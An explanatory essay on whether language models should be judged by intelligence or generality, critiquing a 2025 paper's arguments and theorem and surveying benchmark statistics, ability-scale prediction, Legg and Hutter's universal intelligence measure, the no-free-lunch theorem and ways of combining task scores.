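# Intelligence or Generality: What to Ask of Large Language Models

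## What it means to ask whether a language model is intelligent or general

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and estimates how likely each possible word, or piece of a word, is to come next. Developers build one by running a huge amount of writing through a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and changing the numbers slightly each time to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The finished program writes by picking a likely next word, adding it to the text and starting again. Developers usually train it further with examples of helpful replies and rewards for good answers. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on programs of this kind.

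People who assess language models disagree about what to look for. Some want to know whether a model is intelligent, meaning that something inside it explains why it succeeds at so many tasks. Others want to know how wide a range of tasks it does well and care little about what is inside. This difference often causes problems when assessing machines, though it rarely does with people.

The question of range arises because a language model, unlike most software, accepts almost any written task. A chess program can only take a board position and return a move. A language model takes text, and nearly any request a person can write down is text with a natural continuation. For example, the most likely text to follow an English sentence and the words "In French:" is a French sentence, and the most likely text to follow a page of faulty code and a request to fix it is a corrected page.

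Predicting such continuations takes more than grammar, because nobody can complete "The capital of Mongolia is" from syntax alone. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article for Scientific American, George Musser reports an argument from Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, that builds on this point. In people, language is a distinct faculty, so brain damage can take away a person's words but leave the ability to do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas finds no such clean separation in language models, and he concludes that once a model has mastered language, people can ask it to do an open-ended range of things. That seems right, but only testing can show how well the model answers.

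### Tasks, scores and traits

A task is a kind of problem, such as translating German news into English, with some way of telling a good result from a bad one. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models on equal terms. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that present benchmarks. The review treats a benchmark's items as a small sample of those that could test the same thing, so how its makers choose them matters a good deal. Just over a fifth of the articles did not define what their benchmarks were meant to measure.

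Skill is performance on a particular task, however the system came by it. François Chollet (2019) pointed out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that developers can give a system as much skill at a given task as they like if they have enough training data, or enough knowledge to build in by hand. Capability is the level that a system reaches. A program that handles three-digit sums and a program that proves new theorems both do mathematics, but at very different levels of capability.

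A latent trait is a property that people can't observe directly and instead infer from a pattern of scores. When a pupil does well in algebra, geometry and mechanics, for example, a teacher credits the pupil with mathematical ability. The phrase is useful if it lets the teacher predict how the pupil will do in statistics, a subject the pupil hasn't started, but it explains nothing if it only restates the three marks.

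A language model is intelligent, in the realist sense, if its successes are explained by a latent trait, a real capacity for which test scores are only evidence. Its generality depends on how many kinds of task it does well, and how well. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) make nearly the same distinction in *On the Measure of a Model* and would drop the question of whether a model is intelligent.

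Two programs could pass the same thousand tasks in different ways, one by running a separate routine for each task and the other by applying a single method to all of them. They would be equally general on those tasks, which is all that matters to someone who cares only about range. A realist would also care how they pass, because only the program with the single method looks like a candidate for having a shared capacity. That difference ought to show up when the programs are given a new task.

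### Level and breadth

A system's level and its breadth can vary separately. Musser illustrates this with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. It's a good contrast, but it depends on setting a low bar for "general". In an invented example with five tasks (arithmetic, translating a letter, summarising a report, answering history questions and writing a short program), the calculator scores 100 out of 100 in arithmetic and zero on the rest, while an early language model scores between 15 and 30 on all five. If the pass mark is 10, the language model can do all five tasks and the calculator can do one. If the pass mark is 50, the language model can do none of them, so the calculator is broader.

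A claim about a system's breadth means little without a standard for how well the system must do each task for it to count. A system with no ability at any task has no breadth. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and tests, describes a 2023 scheme by Morris and colleagues that separately rates a system's depth, meaning its performance against human levels, and its breadth. The scheme allows only two values for breadth, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this in 2025 and proposed five levels, the highest of which is a system that can do every cognitive task humans can do. Their objection seems fair, because most of the interesting systems are broader than a calculator but can't do everything.

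Some evidence suggests that the separation is more than a matter of definition. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) measured the two properties separately in humans, other animals and AI systems, using several cognitive and perceptual tests, and found that the properties can diverge in individuals.

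Another argument for separating intelligence from generality circulates on internet forums. It holds that someone with a PhD is more intelligent than a child but not more general. Its proponent adds that humans are much more intelligent than chimpanzees but hardly more general. On this view, even a mouse is highly general, because it predicts what it will sense next, reacts with movements in real time and learns from its wrong predictions. The proponent also considers a mouse brain a small version of the same design as a human brain.

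The argument assumes that generality belongs to the design of a mind, meaning the kinds of problem it could take on or learn, regardless of what it can do today. If generality instead means the range of tasks that someone performs well, a four-year-old is not as general as a person with a PhD. The adult can read a contract, do long division and fill in a tax return. The child can do none of these, and can do little that the adult can't. The two are equally general only if the child counts as already covering the same range at a lower level, because the child could learn all of it. That is a sensible notion of generality, but it is much harder to test, because it requires knowing what a mind could learn as well as what it does.

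People who favor the distinction between intelligence and generality disagree on how to apply it. The entry *general intelligence* on the wiki of the forum LessWrong allows for a mind that is weaker than a human's but still highly general, yet it treats humans as significantly more general than chimpanzees. If generality is measured by real-time contact with the physical world, a mouse is more general than any text-only model, including the ones Agüera y Arcas considers general.

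### How the two questions became one

The confusion is as old as the field. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon defined "the AI problem" as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent "if a human were so behaving" (quoted in *Passed the Turing Test*, 2024). In Minsky's better-known 1968 definition, as worded in *A brief history of AI* (2021), AI is the science of "making machines do things that would require intelligence if done by men".

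In Minsky's wording, a person needs intelligence to do the task, but it is left open whether a machine does too. José Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, thought that AI systems had mostly done these tasks "without featuring intelligence". He saw this as one reason for their success, since a system with a single function performs it more predictably than a person would. He added that when the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, one could say that the research team had really won.

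Chollet explains why we can safely infer intelligence from skill in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have learned to, using an ability that would be useful for many other things. A chess program may play well because its programmers did most of the thinking. Its performance may therefore be weak evidence of intelligence, even though the same performance by a person would be strong evidence.

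McCarthy worried more about breadth. His lecture draft, *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1971), already calls for "a general artificial intelligence that can tackle any problem doable by a human". He never published the lecture, because he could not put his thoughts into satisfactory written form, and tried again fifteen years later. The published version, *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1987), reports that the problem was almost as unsolved as ever. One symptom was that a small addition to the idea of a program often forced its makers to rewrite the whole thing, beginning with the data structures. Another was that no one knew how to build a store of common-sense knowledge that any program could use. MYCIN, a medical program, had many rules for identifying the bacterium behind a patient's illness from symptoms and laboratory results, but its programmers had no way to express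 in it that bacteria are organisms that grow inside the body.

McCarthy complained that programs lacked range, and he attributed this to the way they represented knowledge. He thought a program would become general by having the right internal structure. This is close to what a realist means by intelligence, and it helps explain why later writers could use "generality" to mean either a wide range of successes or whatever produces them.

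The phrase "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, then combined both properties in one name. Its earliest known use is in a paper about future weapons, Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). Gubrud meant systems that match or exceed the human brain "in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can be used in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Complexity and speed describe the inside of a system, while usefulness in any operation describes its range.

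The term spread through other people, who hadn't read Gubrud. Ben Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book in about 2002 under the provisional title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it, but one attraction was the echo of the g factor, the single statistical variable psychologists use to account for much of the variation in people's scores across different mental tests. "General intelligence" in the psychologists' sense is a latent trait, but AGI was usually contrasted with "narrow AI", and in that contrast "general" refers to the range of tasks.

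Goertzel found both "general" and "intelligence" problematic, because no real system will ever be totally general and nobody has a completely clear idea of what intelligence is. In *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010), he had already proposed a formal "degree of generality", distinct from a system's degree of intelligence, but the distinction did not catch on with the wider public. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023) listed several meanings of AGI still in use, including having roughly the sort of general intelligence that humans have, having intelligence that isn't tied to a very specific set of tasks, and being able to carry learning into very different contexts. Musser observes that many people have more recently come to use the term for superhuman ability, which adds a level of ability to its meaning. Partly because the definitions differ in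 these ways, he could respond to OpenAI's September 2026 statement that AGI might have arrived or be imminent by saying that it had arrived several years earlier by some older definitions, but that AI still lacked essential faculties by others.

### What hangs on the choice

The choice of question also determines the choice of tests. Hernández-Orallo traces this back to the founders of AI. If AI is the making of intelligent machines, as McCarthy put it elsewhere, evaluators ought to measure how intelligent the machines are. If it is what Minsky described, they only need to check whether the machines do the tasks well, which is what most evaluators have done. A firm that wants a model to answer customers, summarise contracts and reconcile accounts should collect a fair sample of those jobs and score the results. Puzzles of a kind new to the model would be mostly irrelevant to the firm. They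 may be the best items available to a researcher looking for an underlying capacity, because success on familiar puzzles could reflect skill acquired from training data.

The choice also affects what people take a high score to show. If a model beats most humans on an IQ test, a realist may see evidence of a capacity that will show up in other work, provided that the test measures the same thing in a machine as in a person. Someone asking about range would treat the test as just one more task. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the realist's inference. They argue that puzzle solving may go together with wider abilities in humans, but that this is at best a correlation within one species, and that a model's excellent IQ score does not warrant conclusions about other kinds of task.

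*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, points out that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that the party making the claim chooses the set and can enlarge or narrow it afterwards. A developer who reports success on 95 of 100 tasks has shown a wide range only if those tasks fairly represent the work people have in mind, and the percentage doesn't indicate whether they do.

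## The argument for judging models by generality instead of intelligence

Dhar and colleagues argue that evaluators should ask how widely and reliably a language model performs instead of whether it is intelligent. Their short workshop paper, from November 2025, mixes philosophy with some mathematics. Their practical advice is mostly sound, but several of their arguments for it contain mistakes that are easy to make when measuring either intelligence or generality.

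*Intelligence or Generality* raises two objections to judging models by intelligence. First, nobody agrees on what intelligence is. Neuroscientists have not tied it to a feature of the brain, and cognitive scientists have produced contradictory theories of it. It may be only a loose family of abilities shaped by culture, upbringing and surroundings. Second, the tests people use to measure intelligence in language models are bad at identifying the models that people find useful.

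The disagreement about definitions is a weak argument on its own, since people made good use of thermometers long before physicists settled what heat was. "Generality" also has more than one definition, even within this paper. The complaint about usefulness is more serious, because if it's right, a developer who aims for high scores on intelligence tests may end up with a worse product.

### Puzzle scores and usefulness

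The evidence for that complaint is two charts. One compares models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two sets of abstract grid puzzles, with their ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The other shows how models do on three more ordinary tasks: science questions (OpenBookQA), programming questions (StackUnseen), and entity extraction, which means picking out names and similar items from a text. Dhar and colleagues report that a model with a higher ARC score does not necessarily do better on LMArena or perform reliably on the ordinary tasks.

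This is weak evidence as it stands. The text calls the correlation "limited" but gives neither a correlation coefficient nor the number of models in the charts. "Not necessarily" is compatible with quite a strong correlation, just as a taller person isn't necessarily heavier even though height is a decent guide to weight. With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so a chart of ten models could look scattered even if the two scores were fairly closely related. The abstract by Dhar and colleagues also lists summarisation among the practical tasks that intelligence fails to predict, but neither chart includes a summarisation task.

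LMArena is also a questionable standard of usefulness. People may vote for an answer because they like its tone. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites research that found selective reporting of commercial models' results had distorted comparisons on the site's leaderboard.

Repeating the comparison with today's best models would be difficult for a different reason, because their scores vary little or not at all. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, the leaderboard for the puzzles, five recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in October and November 2026, so those scores can't correlate with any other measure. On ARC-AGI-2, the same models range only from 91.3% to 95.8%.

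If a careful study did find little connection between ARC scores and usefulness, though, it would follow that people shouldn't choose a model by its ARC score. A realist could still say that there is such a thing as intelligence in a language model and that ARC is a poor test of it.

The finding would also be awkward for people who prefer generality. If scores on different tasks don't correlate, a model's average depends heavily on which tasks the evaluator includes and how much each one counts. In an invented example, model A scores 80 on puzzles and 40 on conversation, while model B scores 50 and 60. With equal weights, A wins 60 to 55. If puzzles count for only a quarter, B wins 57.5 to 50. Such reversals will happen more often the less the scores correlate.

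### Three assumptions and their formulas

According to Dhar and colleagues, people who test models for intelligence rely on three often unstated assumptions. Generality is the assumption that developers should build all-purpose systems. Stability is the assumption that intelligence consists of doing well on a fixed set of important tasks. Realism is the assumption that intelligence is a real property of a system and that evaluators should try to measure the property itself. Dhar and colleagues argue that evaluators need only the generality assumption.

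The formal versions start from a set of tasks, which may be infinite, and a task distribution Q, which gives each task a weight. Write f(M, t) for model M's score on task t, on a scale from 0 to 1, and E for the average over tasks drawn from Q. The three assumptions then give three ways to score a model:

- Generality: E[f(M, t)]
- Stability: F(the scores f(M, t) for every task t in S)
- Realism: E[gₜ(I(M))]

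The generality score is the model's average over the whole distribution. In the stability score, S is a fixed benchmark and F is any rule, chosen beforehand, for combining the scores on it. In the realist score, I(M) is a list of numbers that describes the model's inner capacities, and gₜ is a "decoding function" for task t, which turns that list into a score on the task. A realist about school marks might describe a pupil by two numbers, one for mathematical and one for verbal ability, and have a different decoding function for each exam.

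The generality formula doesn't require breadth. If Q puts all its weight on chess, a chess program that always wins gets a perfect score for generality. Any breadth has to come from Q, and the formula doesn't specify how to choose it.

An evaluator who wants the generality score also has to use the formula for stability in practice. No one can test a model on infinitely many tasks, so the evaluator has to pick a finite set and combine the results, which is what the formula describes. Someone who believes in stability would then keep that set, while Dhar and colleagues would replace it as models master the old tasks and people find new uses for models, which is a good reason to prefer their approach.

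The realist formula gives the same number as the generality formula. This is easy to show because the paper puts no restriction on the decoding functions. I(M) can be a serial number unique to each model, and the decoding function for each task can look up that number and return the model's score on the task. Then gₜ(I(M)) equals f(M, t) for every model and task, so the averages are equal and no test result could favour one formula over the other. The realist formula differs only in adding an explanation of where the scores come from, and a serial number explains very little about that.

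Realism becomes a substantive claim when the realist restricts the functions. Suppose the realist claims that a single number describes each model, and that a higher number never makes a model worse at any task. A pocket calculator beats an early language model at arithmetic but loses to it at translation, so no single number can rank the two, and the claim is false. If the realist allows two numbers, one for calculation and one for language, the claim is consistent with this example. People who believe in intelligence argue about how many capacities there are and how they affect each task, and the formula doesn't settle either question.

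### The three engineers

To show that someone can pursue generality without making the other two assumptions, Dhar and colleagues imagine three engineers who each design a robot to play handball, badminton and polo.

The generality engineer tunes a robot for the best possible average performance across all three sports, and the resulting robot adapts flexibly to each. The stability engineer assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and builds a robot that excels at both but fails at polo. The realist engineer assumes that athletic intelligence exists, writes it down as a list of numbers, and expects performance in each sport to follow from the list. This doesn't work, supposedly because the sports have incompatible requirements and no finite list of numbers can capture all three.

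The realist fails here only by stipulation. A finite list of the robot's scores in handball, badminton and polo captures its performance in all three sports perfectly if the decoding function for each sport reads off the matching score. A realist might find this list unsatisfying, but it meets the definition.

If the sports require incompatible changes to the robot, all three engineers have a problem. A change that improves its polo but spoils its badminton is just as much of a problem for someone who cares about the average. The generality engineer supposedly solves this by finding a representation "that transfers flexibly across all tasks". A realist would ask what that representation is, if it isn't athletic intelligence.

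The contest with the stability engineer isn't quite fair either, because the generality engineer knew that polo was coming and the stability engineer left it out. If all three robots had to play ice hockey, which nobody had planned for, nothing in the story suggests that the generality engineer's robot could skate.

The thought experiment shows only that an engineer can aim for breadth without believing in a fixed list of tasks or a hidden trait. Such a trait could still contribute to breadth, just as muscle affects a horse's speed even if the farmer breeding for speed has no theory of muscle.

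### When the average is not enough

Dhar and colleagues define generality as an average, then argue that an average can't be the right measure. Suppose two systems each face fifty easy tasks and fifty hard ones. One succeeds at all the easy tasks and fails all the hard ones, and the other does the reverse. Both average 50%, yet nobody would treat them as equivalent, and if the share of easy tasks grew, the first system's score would rise and the second's would fall. They conclude that any rule based only on the average gives the same score to systems that behave quite differently.

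*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a model that scored 79.8% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. That score doesn't help predict whether the model will solve a particular problem, even if we know that the problem is very easy or very hard.

But the paper's formal definition of generality itself depends only on the average. To fix this, Dhar and colleagues add a second measure, which orders tasks by difficulty and treats a system as more general the less its successes spread out along that scale. The paper calls both measures generality, but their results can differ. A system that succeeds at every easy task and nothing else may look very general on the second measure and mediocre on the first.

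The second measure also needs a difficulty function, a rule that puts every task on one scale of difficulty. The original definition didn't need one. The authors say that evaluators can do without a latent trait because it adds nothing to the observed pattern of success and failure. That's true of the pattern itself. But evaluators already need some view of what polo and badminton have in common to decide that polo is harder, in a sense that will help predict how a new robot does at both.

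### What the theorem proves

The mathematical part of the case is a theorem about a model's average error across many tasks, even though the case also argues that the average is not enough. An evaluator draws n tasks at random from Q and tests the model on m items from each to estimate its average error over all of Q, including the tasks the evaluator didn't draw.

The estimate can go wrong in two ways. The m items may be an unlucky sample of their task, and the n tasks may be an unlucky sample of Q. In their proof, Dhar and colleagues put a limit on each kind of error and add the two together. Up to a constant factor, the total error is then at most

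√((C + ln(n/δ))/m) + √((C + ln(1/δ))/n)

where C stands for the complexity of the set of models under consideration and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The first term shrinks as the evaluator adds items to each task, and the second shrinks as the evaluator adds tasks. So far this is fine.

But the proof ends with a different formula, √((C + ln(1/δ))/(nm)), from which the authors infer that testing on n tasks cuts the error by a factor of √n. This formula doesn't follow from the earlier one, which is a sum of two positive terms and so can't be smaller than either of them. The new formula is usually much smaller than both.

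A numerical example shows how much the step matters. Suppose the evaluator uses 100 tasks with 1,000 items each, and the complexity and logarithm terms equal 10 in each formula. The first term is then √(10/1000), or 0.10, and the second is √(10/100), or about 0.32, for a total of about 0.42. The formula in the conclusion gives √(10/100,000), or 0.01. On a scale from 0 to 1, a guarantee that the error is at most 0.01 would be excellent, but a bound of 0.42 is close to useless. Even with infinitely many items per task, the second term would keep the bound at about 0.32.

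The smaller formula does roughly describe a different situation, one covered by an older result. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011), which first appeared in 2000 and which the theorem is meant to extend, studies a program that learns from many related tasks. It considers two cases. In the first, the program will go on to face new tasks from the same environment, and the guarantee requires many tasks as well as many examples of each. For an error margin of ε, it needs at least 64/ε² tasks, which is 6,400 tasks for a margin of 0.1. That many are enough to prove the guarantee, but a program may well manage with far fewer in practice. In the second case, the program only has to do well on the n tasks it trained on. No minimum number of tasks is then required, and the number of examples needed per task falls, at best, in proportion to 1/n.

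An error that shrinks with the product of n and m belongs to Baxter's second case, where the set of tasks is fixed. This is a problem because "Intelligence or Generality" rejects the stability assumption, which is that the set of tasks is fixed. For questions about tasks outside the set, the number of tasks becomes the limiting factor.

Ordinary sampling statistics give a less pessimistic version of the same lesson for an evaluator with one finished model. If the model is tested on n tasks with m items each, the typical error of its average score is √(τ²/n + σ²/(nm)), where τ is how much its success rate varies between tasks and σ is how much results vary between items within a task. Suppose τ is 0.3 and σ is 0.4.

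| Tasks (n) | Items per task (m) | Total items | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.030 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.033 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 100,000 | 0.003 |

With 100 tasks, discarding 99% of the 100,000 items hardly changes the error. Spreading the same 100,000 items over 10,000 tasks makes the error about nine times smaller. A developer who reports results on 100,000 questions may therefore have told us a lot about a few dozen tasks but little about generality.

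The corrected theorem supports the practical advice better than the original did. With a single task, n is 1 and the second term is √10, or about 3.2. Since the true error can't exceed 1, the formula guarantees nothing about the rest of Q. Dhar and colleagues leave this term out when they describe testing on a single task, which makes that practice look better than it is.

The theorem has two limits. It assumes that the evaluator draws tasks independently from Q, but nobody has a complete list of tasks and weights to draw from. If a benchmark's makers choose tasks because they are easy to mark, adding more such tasks won't correct the bias. The theorem also doesn't support generality over intelligence, since even a psychologist who believes in general intelligence will want to give people many different tests, for much the same reason.

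### Three objections and Occam's razor

Dhar and colleagues reply to three objections. One is that the field already does multitask learning. They answer that developers train models on many tasks, but people still treat success on a single benchmark as a sign of intelligence. If multitask learning guided evaluation, they say, evaluators would routinely specify task distributions and report error bounds. This is a fair criticism of how people report results but less fair to the benchmarks, since Dhar and colleagues name BIG-bench and HELM, two large collections of varied tests, as examples of work that aims at generality.

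Another objection is that a specialised system is enough if it does its job well. Proponents of generality reply that specialised systems tend to be brittle and hard to maintain, and that when tasks keep changing, a system has to be general to be robust. This is persuasive for a company's all-purpose assistant, but much less so for a machine that reads postcodes on envelopes, where the task has barely changed and the ability to do other tasks would add nothing.

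The most important objection is that intelligence is real. People who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, and intelligence seems a natural explanation. Dhar and colleagues answer with Occam's razor, the principle that an explanation shouldn't assume more than it needs. Scores on different tasks could rise and fall together because the tasks make overlapping demands, or because of "shared inductive biases", meaning that a system leans towards certain kinds of solution that happen to suit many problems. If so, intelligence isn't needed to explain the pattern. They allow that intelligence may exist, but think that bringing it into evaluation adds "conceptual weight without operational gains".

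The alternative explanation is closer to realism than it looks. Baxter analyzed a neural network that learns one set of features for all its tasks and a small separate part for each task. Sharing reduces the number of examples needed per task only to the extent that the tasks have common features to learn. So the benefits of multitask learning depend on the learner acquiring something once and reusing it across tasks. A realist could reasonably call this a capacity inside the system that explains why it succeeds at many tasks, which is what "intelligence" was supposed to mean.

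### What a latent trait can predict

The best realist reply is to accept Occam's razor, the principle that we should drop unnecessary assumptions, and point out that people can test whether the assumption of a latent trait is necessary. Like the mathematical ability a teacher sees in a pupil, a latent trait belongs in the evaluation of language models if estimates of it from tasks a model has already done predict its success on new tasks.

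Zhou and colleagues provide the best evidence that something like this is possible. They drew up 18 scales for the demands of a test item, covering abilities such as logical reasoning, branches of knowledge, and a couple of extraneous factors such as the amount of work involved. A language model rates each item on every scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. The idea is to compare these demands with a system's abilities on the same scales. In their example, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and an item demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail, because its second ability is lower than the item demands.

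They rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks and collected answers from 15 language models, the strongest of which, OpenAI's o1, is now well out of date. For each model, they trained a simple statistical predictor to predict whether the model would answer an item correctly, using the item's ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They then tested the predictors on tasks left out of training. Each predictor's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The predictors averaged 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A model's average accuracy, which the generality formula gives, scores 0.5.

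That last comparison makes the method look slightly better than it is, because an average is the same for every item, so it can't rank them and would score 0.5 on any data. A stronger baseline is a language model that Zhou and colleagues trained to predict success directly from the text of the question, without ability scales. It scored 0.79 on new tasks and 0.69 on new benchmarks. The scales have a small advantage on new tasks and a clearer one on new benchmarks, although for o1 the advantage on new benchmarks almost disappears (0.710 against 0.704). The researchers attribute the weaker results for strong models partly to a shortage of very difficult items. Training a predictor on the scales also took only 4 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics chip for the language model.

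This is an operational gain, but it doesn't show that intelligence is a single trait. The predictor uses more than a dozen separate demands, and some of its success comes from things that are not abilities, such as how easy the answer is to guess. Dhar and colleagues formally define realism in a way that allows for several capacities, but they mostly criticize the idea of a single underlying trait. These results give some support to realism about several capacities, but little to realism about one.

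Kearns tested the idea of latent capacities more directly, using the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 groups of difficult reasoning and language questions. Kearns estimated five underlying capabilities from 18 of the groups, used the lower-scoring 80% of models to fit how those capabilities relate to scores on the remaining group, and then predicted the top 20%'s scores on it. Kearns repeated this for each group in turn, and the average squared error (on a transformed scale) was 1.156. Predictions from model size alone had an error of 3.561 and were worse on all 19 groups. However, Kearns argues that the single general factor that some researchers have found in language models' scores is largely a stand-in for model size.

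Kearns also tried a method that simply compresses the scores into five summary numbers, without treating them as estimates of anything inside a model. Its error was 1.473, and the difference from 1.156 was not statistically significant. So realists can't treat accurate predictions as proof of a real capacity, because a good summary of past scores can predict new ones about as well. This hardly matters for choosing a model, but it matters a lot for explaining why the model succeeds. Kearns doesn't claim that the five capabilities cause the scores. Researchers could test whether they do by interfering with the parts of a network that seem to carry a capability and seeing whether the scores change as predicted.

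## Scoring generality by averaging over many tasks

Someone who cares only about the range of tasks a model can do doesn't need to settle the dispute over hidden capacities, but does need to turn "expected performance over Q" into a score. This requires choosing tasks, weighting them and combining the results. Calling a model general, rather than more or less general, also requires a threshold. One reasonable set of these choices gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 57%, and another gives it zero.

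### Every environment a computer could produce

The most ambitious approach is to include every task. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, proposed this with Marcus Hutter in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) ranks among the closest things to a consensus definition. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of an agent's capacities, without specifying which capacities those are. A realist would therefore say that they are measuring generality rather than intelligence.

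An agent here is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that returns an observation and a reward after each action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins in every round and the agent guesses how many will land heads. The agent then sees the coins and gets a reward if the guess was right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are biased, a good agent eventually notices and changes its guess. They think almost any game, problem or test fits this pattern.

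An agent's score is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1. The sum runs over every environment that a computer program could produce. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.

The weight 2^(−K) halves with every extra bit in the environment's shortest program. A 5-bit program gives a weight of 1/32 and a 15-bit program gives 1/32,768, so success in the simpler environment counts 1,024 times as much. The weight is also the chance of writing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), the weighting favours simple environments to reward agents that follow Occam's razor.

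Legg and Hutter cap total reward so that evaluators don't have to pick a time horizon. The choice of horizon can change which agent scores higher. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the steady agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter count only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1, so each environment sets how much early rewards count relative to late ones.

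Nobody can use the formula directly, because no procedure computes K for every environment. AIXI, the idealised agent that gets the highest possible score, can't run on any real computer either. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes that the same formula works with a smaller class of environments, but then the evaluator has to choose the tasks again.

The weights would also be odd for most practical purposes. If a realistic simulation of a customer-service desk needs a program of a million bits, its weight is 2^(−1,000,000), so an agent could fail at it completely with no visible effect on its score.

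A deeper problem is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Theorists settle this by choosing a reference machine, which is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching machines changes K by no more than a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages. This is mostly harmless for predicting sequences, since it adds only a limited number of errors. But if the constant is 100 bits, an environment's weight can change by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

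Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of weights can reverse the ranking of agents. In a simplified version of their construction, one agent always presses the left button, and one environment gives full reward as long as the agent presses left, but no reward ever again after any other action. Every computable environment must get some weight, but this one can get 0.99, with the remaining 0.01 shared among all the others. The agent that always presses left then scores at least 0.99, while an agent that tries the right button in the first round scores at most 0.01, however well it does in the other environments.

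For any agent a computer can run, some choice of reference machine puts the agent's score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Another choice puts AIXI, the best agent under the original machine, arbitrarily close to the minimum. To his credit, Hutter helped prove these results about his own measure.

Such machines are rigged, but nobody has an agreed test for a machine that isn't. Leike and Hutter saw no prospect of one, and without it they consider the score entirely subjective.

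### No free lunch

Giving every task the same weight to make the score fairer doesn't help, as the no-free-lunch theorem shows. Roughly, if every possible problem of a given kind counts equally, every method has the same average performance on cases it hasn't yet seen. David Wolpert proved a version for learning from examples in 1996, and he and William Macready proved one for search problems in 1997.

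For example, a program sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to guess the third. One program always guesses that the third digit will match the second, and another always guesses that it will differ. Each is right for four of the eight possible strings. Any other rule also gets four right, because each opening pair appears once followed by 0 and once followed by 1. But if we count 000 and 111 four times each, as in a world where things tend to stay the same, the program that guesses a match is right in 10 of 14 cases and the other is right in 4.

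So one system can be more general than another only relative to a distribution that gives some tasks more weight than others. The theorem does not apply to Legg and Hutter's weights because they are higher for simpler environments, but the choice of reference machine determines which environments count as simple.

The theorem does not show that an all-purpose assistant is impossible, though people sometimes read it that way. Most of the problems it averages over have no pattern, and nobody wants them solved. The tasks people care about share a lot of structure, so one system can be good at very many of them.

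*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) uses driving to illustrate the dependence on tasks. Nobody should want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because an ordinary self-driving system starts with knowledge of roads and would do better on Earth, though worse in environments unrelated to driving. The same work cites a proof by Hutter that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no agent can beat it in one environment without doing worse in another. But Leike and Hutter later proved that every agent, even one that always presses left, has this property if all computable environments count, so it does not set AIXI apart.

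### How to combine the scores

Suppose two evaluators agree on four tasks and weight them equally. Model X scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, while model Y scores 0.65 on all four. The evaluators can still disagree about which model is more general.

| Rule | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Geometric mean | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.65 |

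The geometric mean multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root. The harmonic mean averages their reciprocals and takes the reciprocal of the result. As Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, points out, all of these rules belong to one family, the power means:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and −1 gives the harmonic mean. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p nears 0, and the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. The lower p is, the less a strength can make up for a weakness. X has already lost its lead at p = 0.5, where Y scores 0.65 to X's 0.625.

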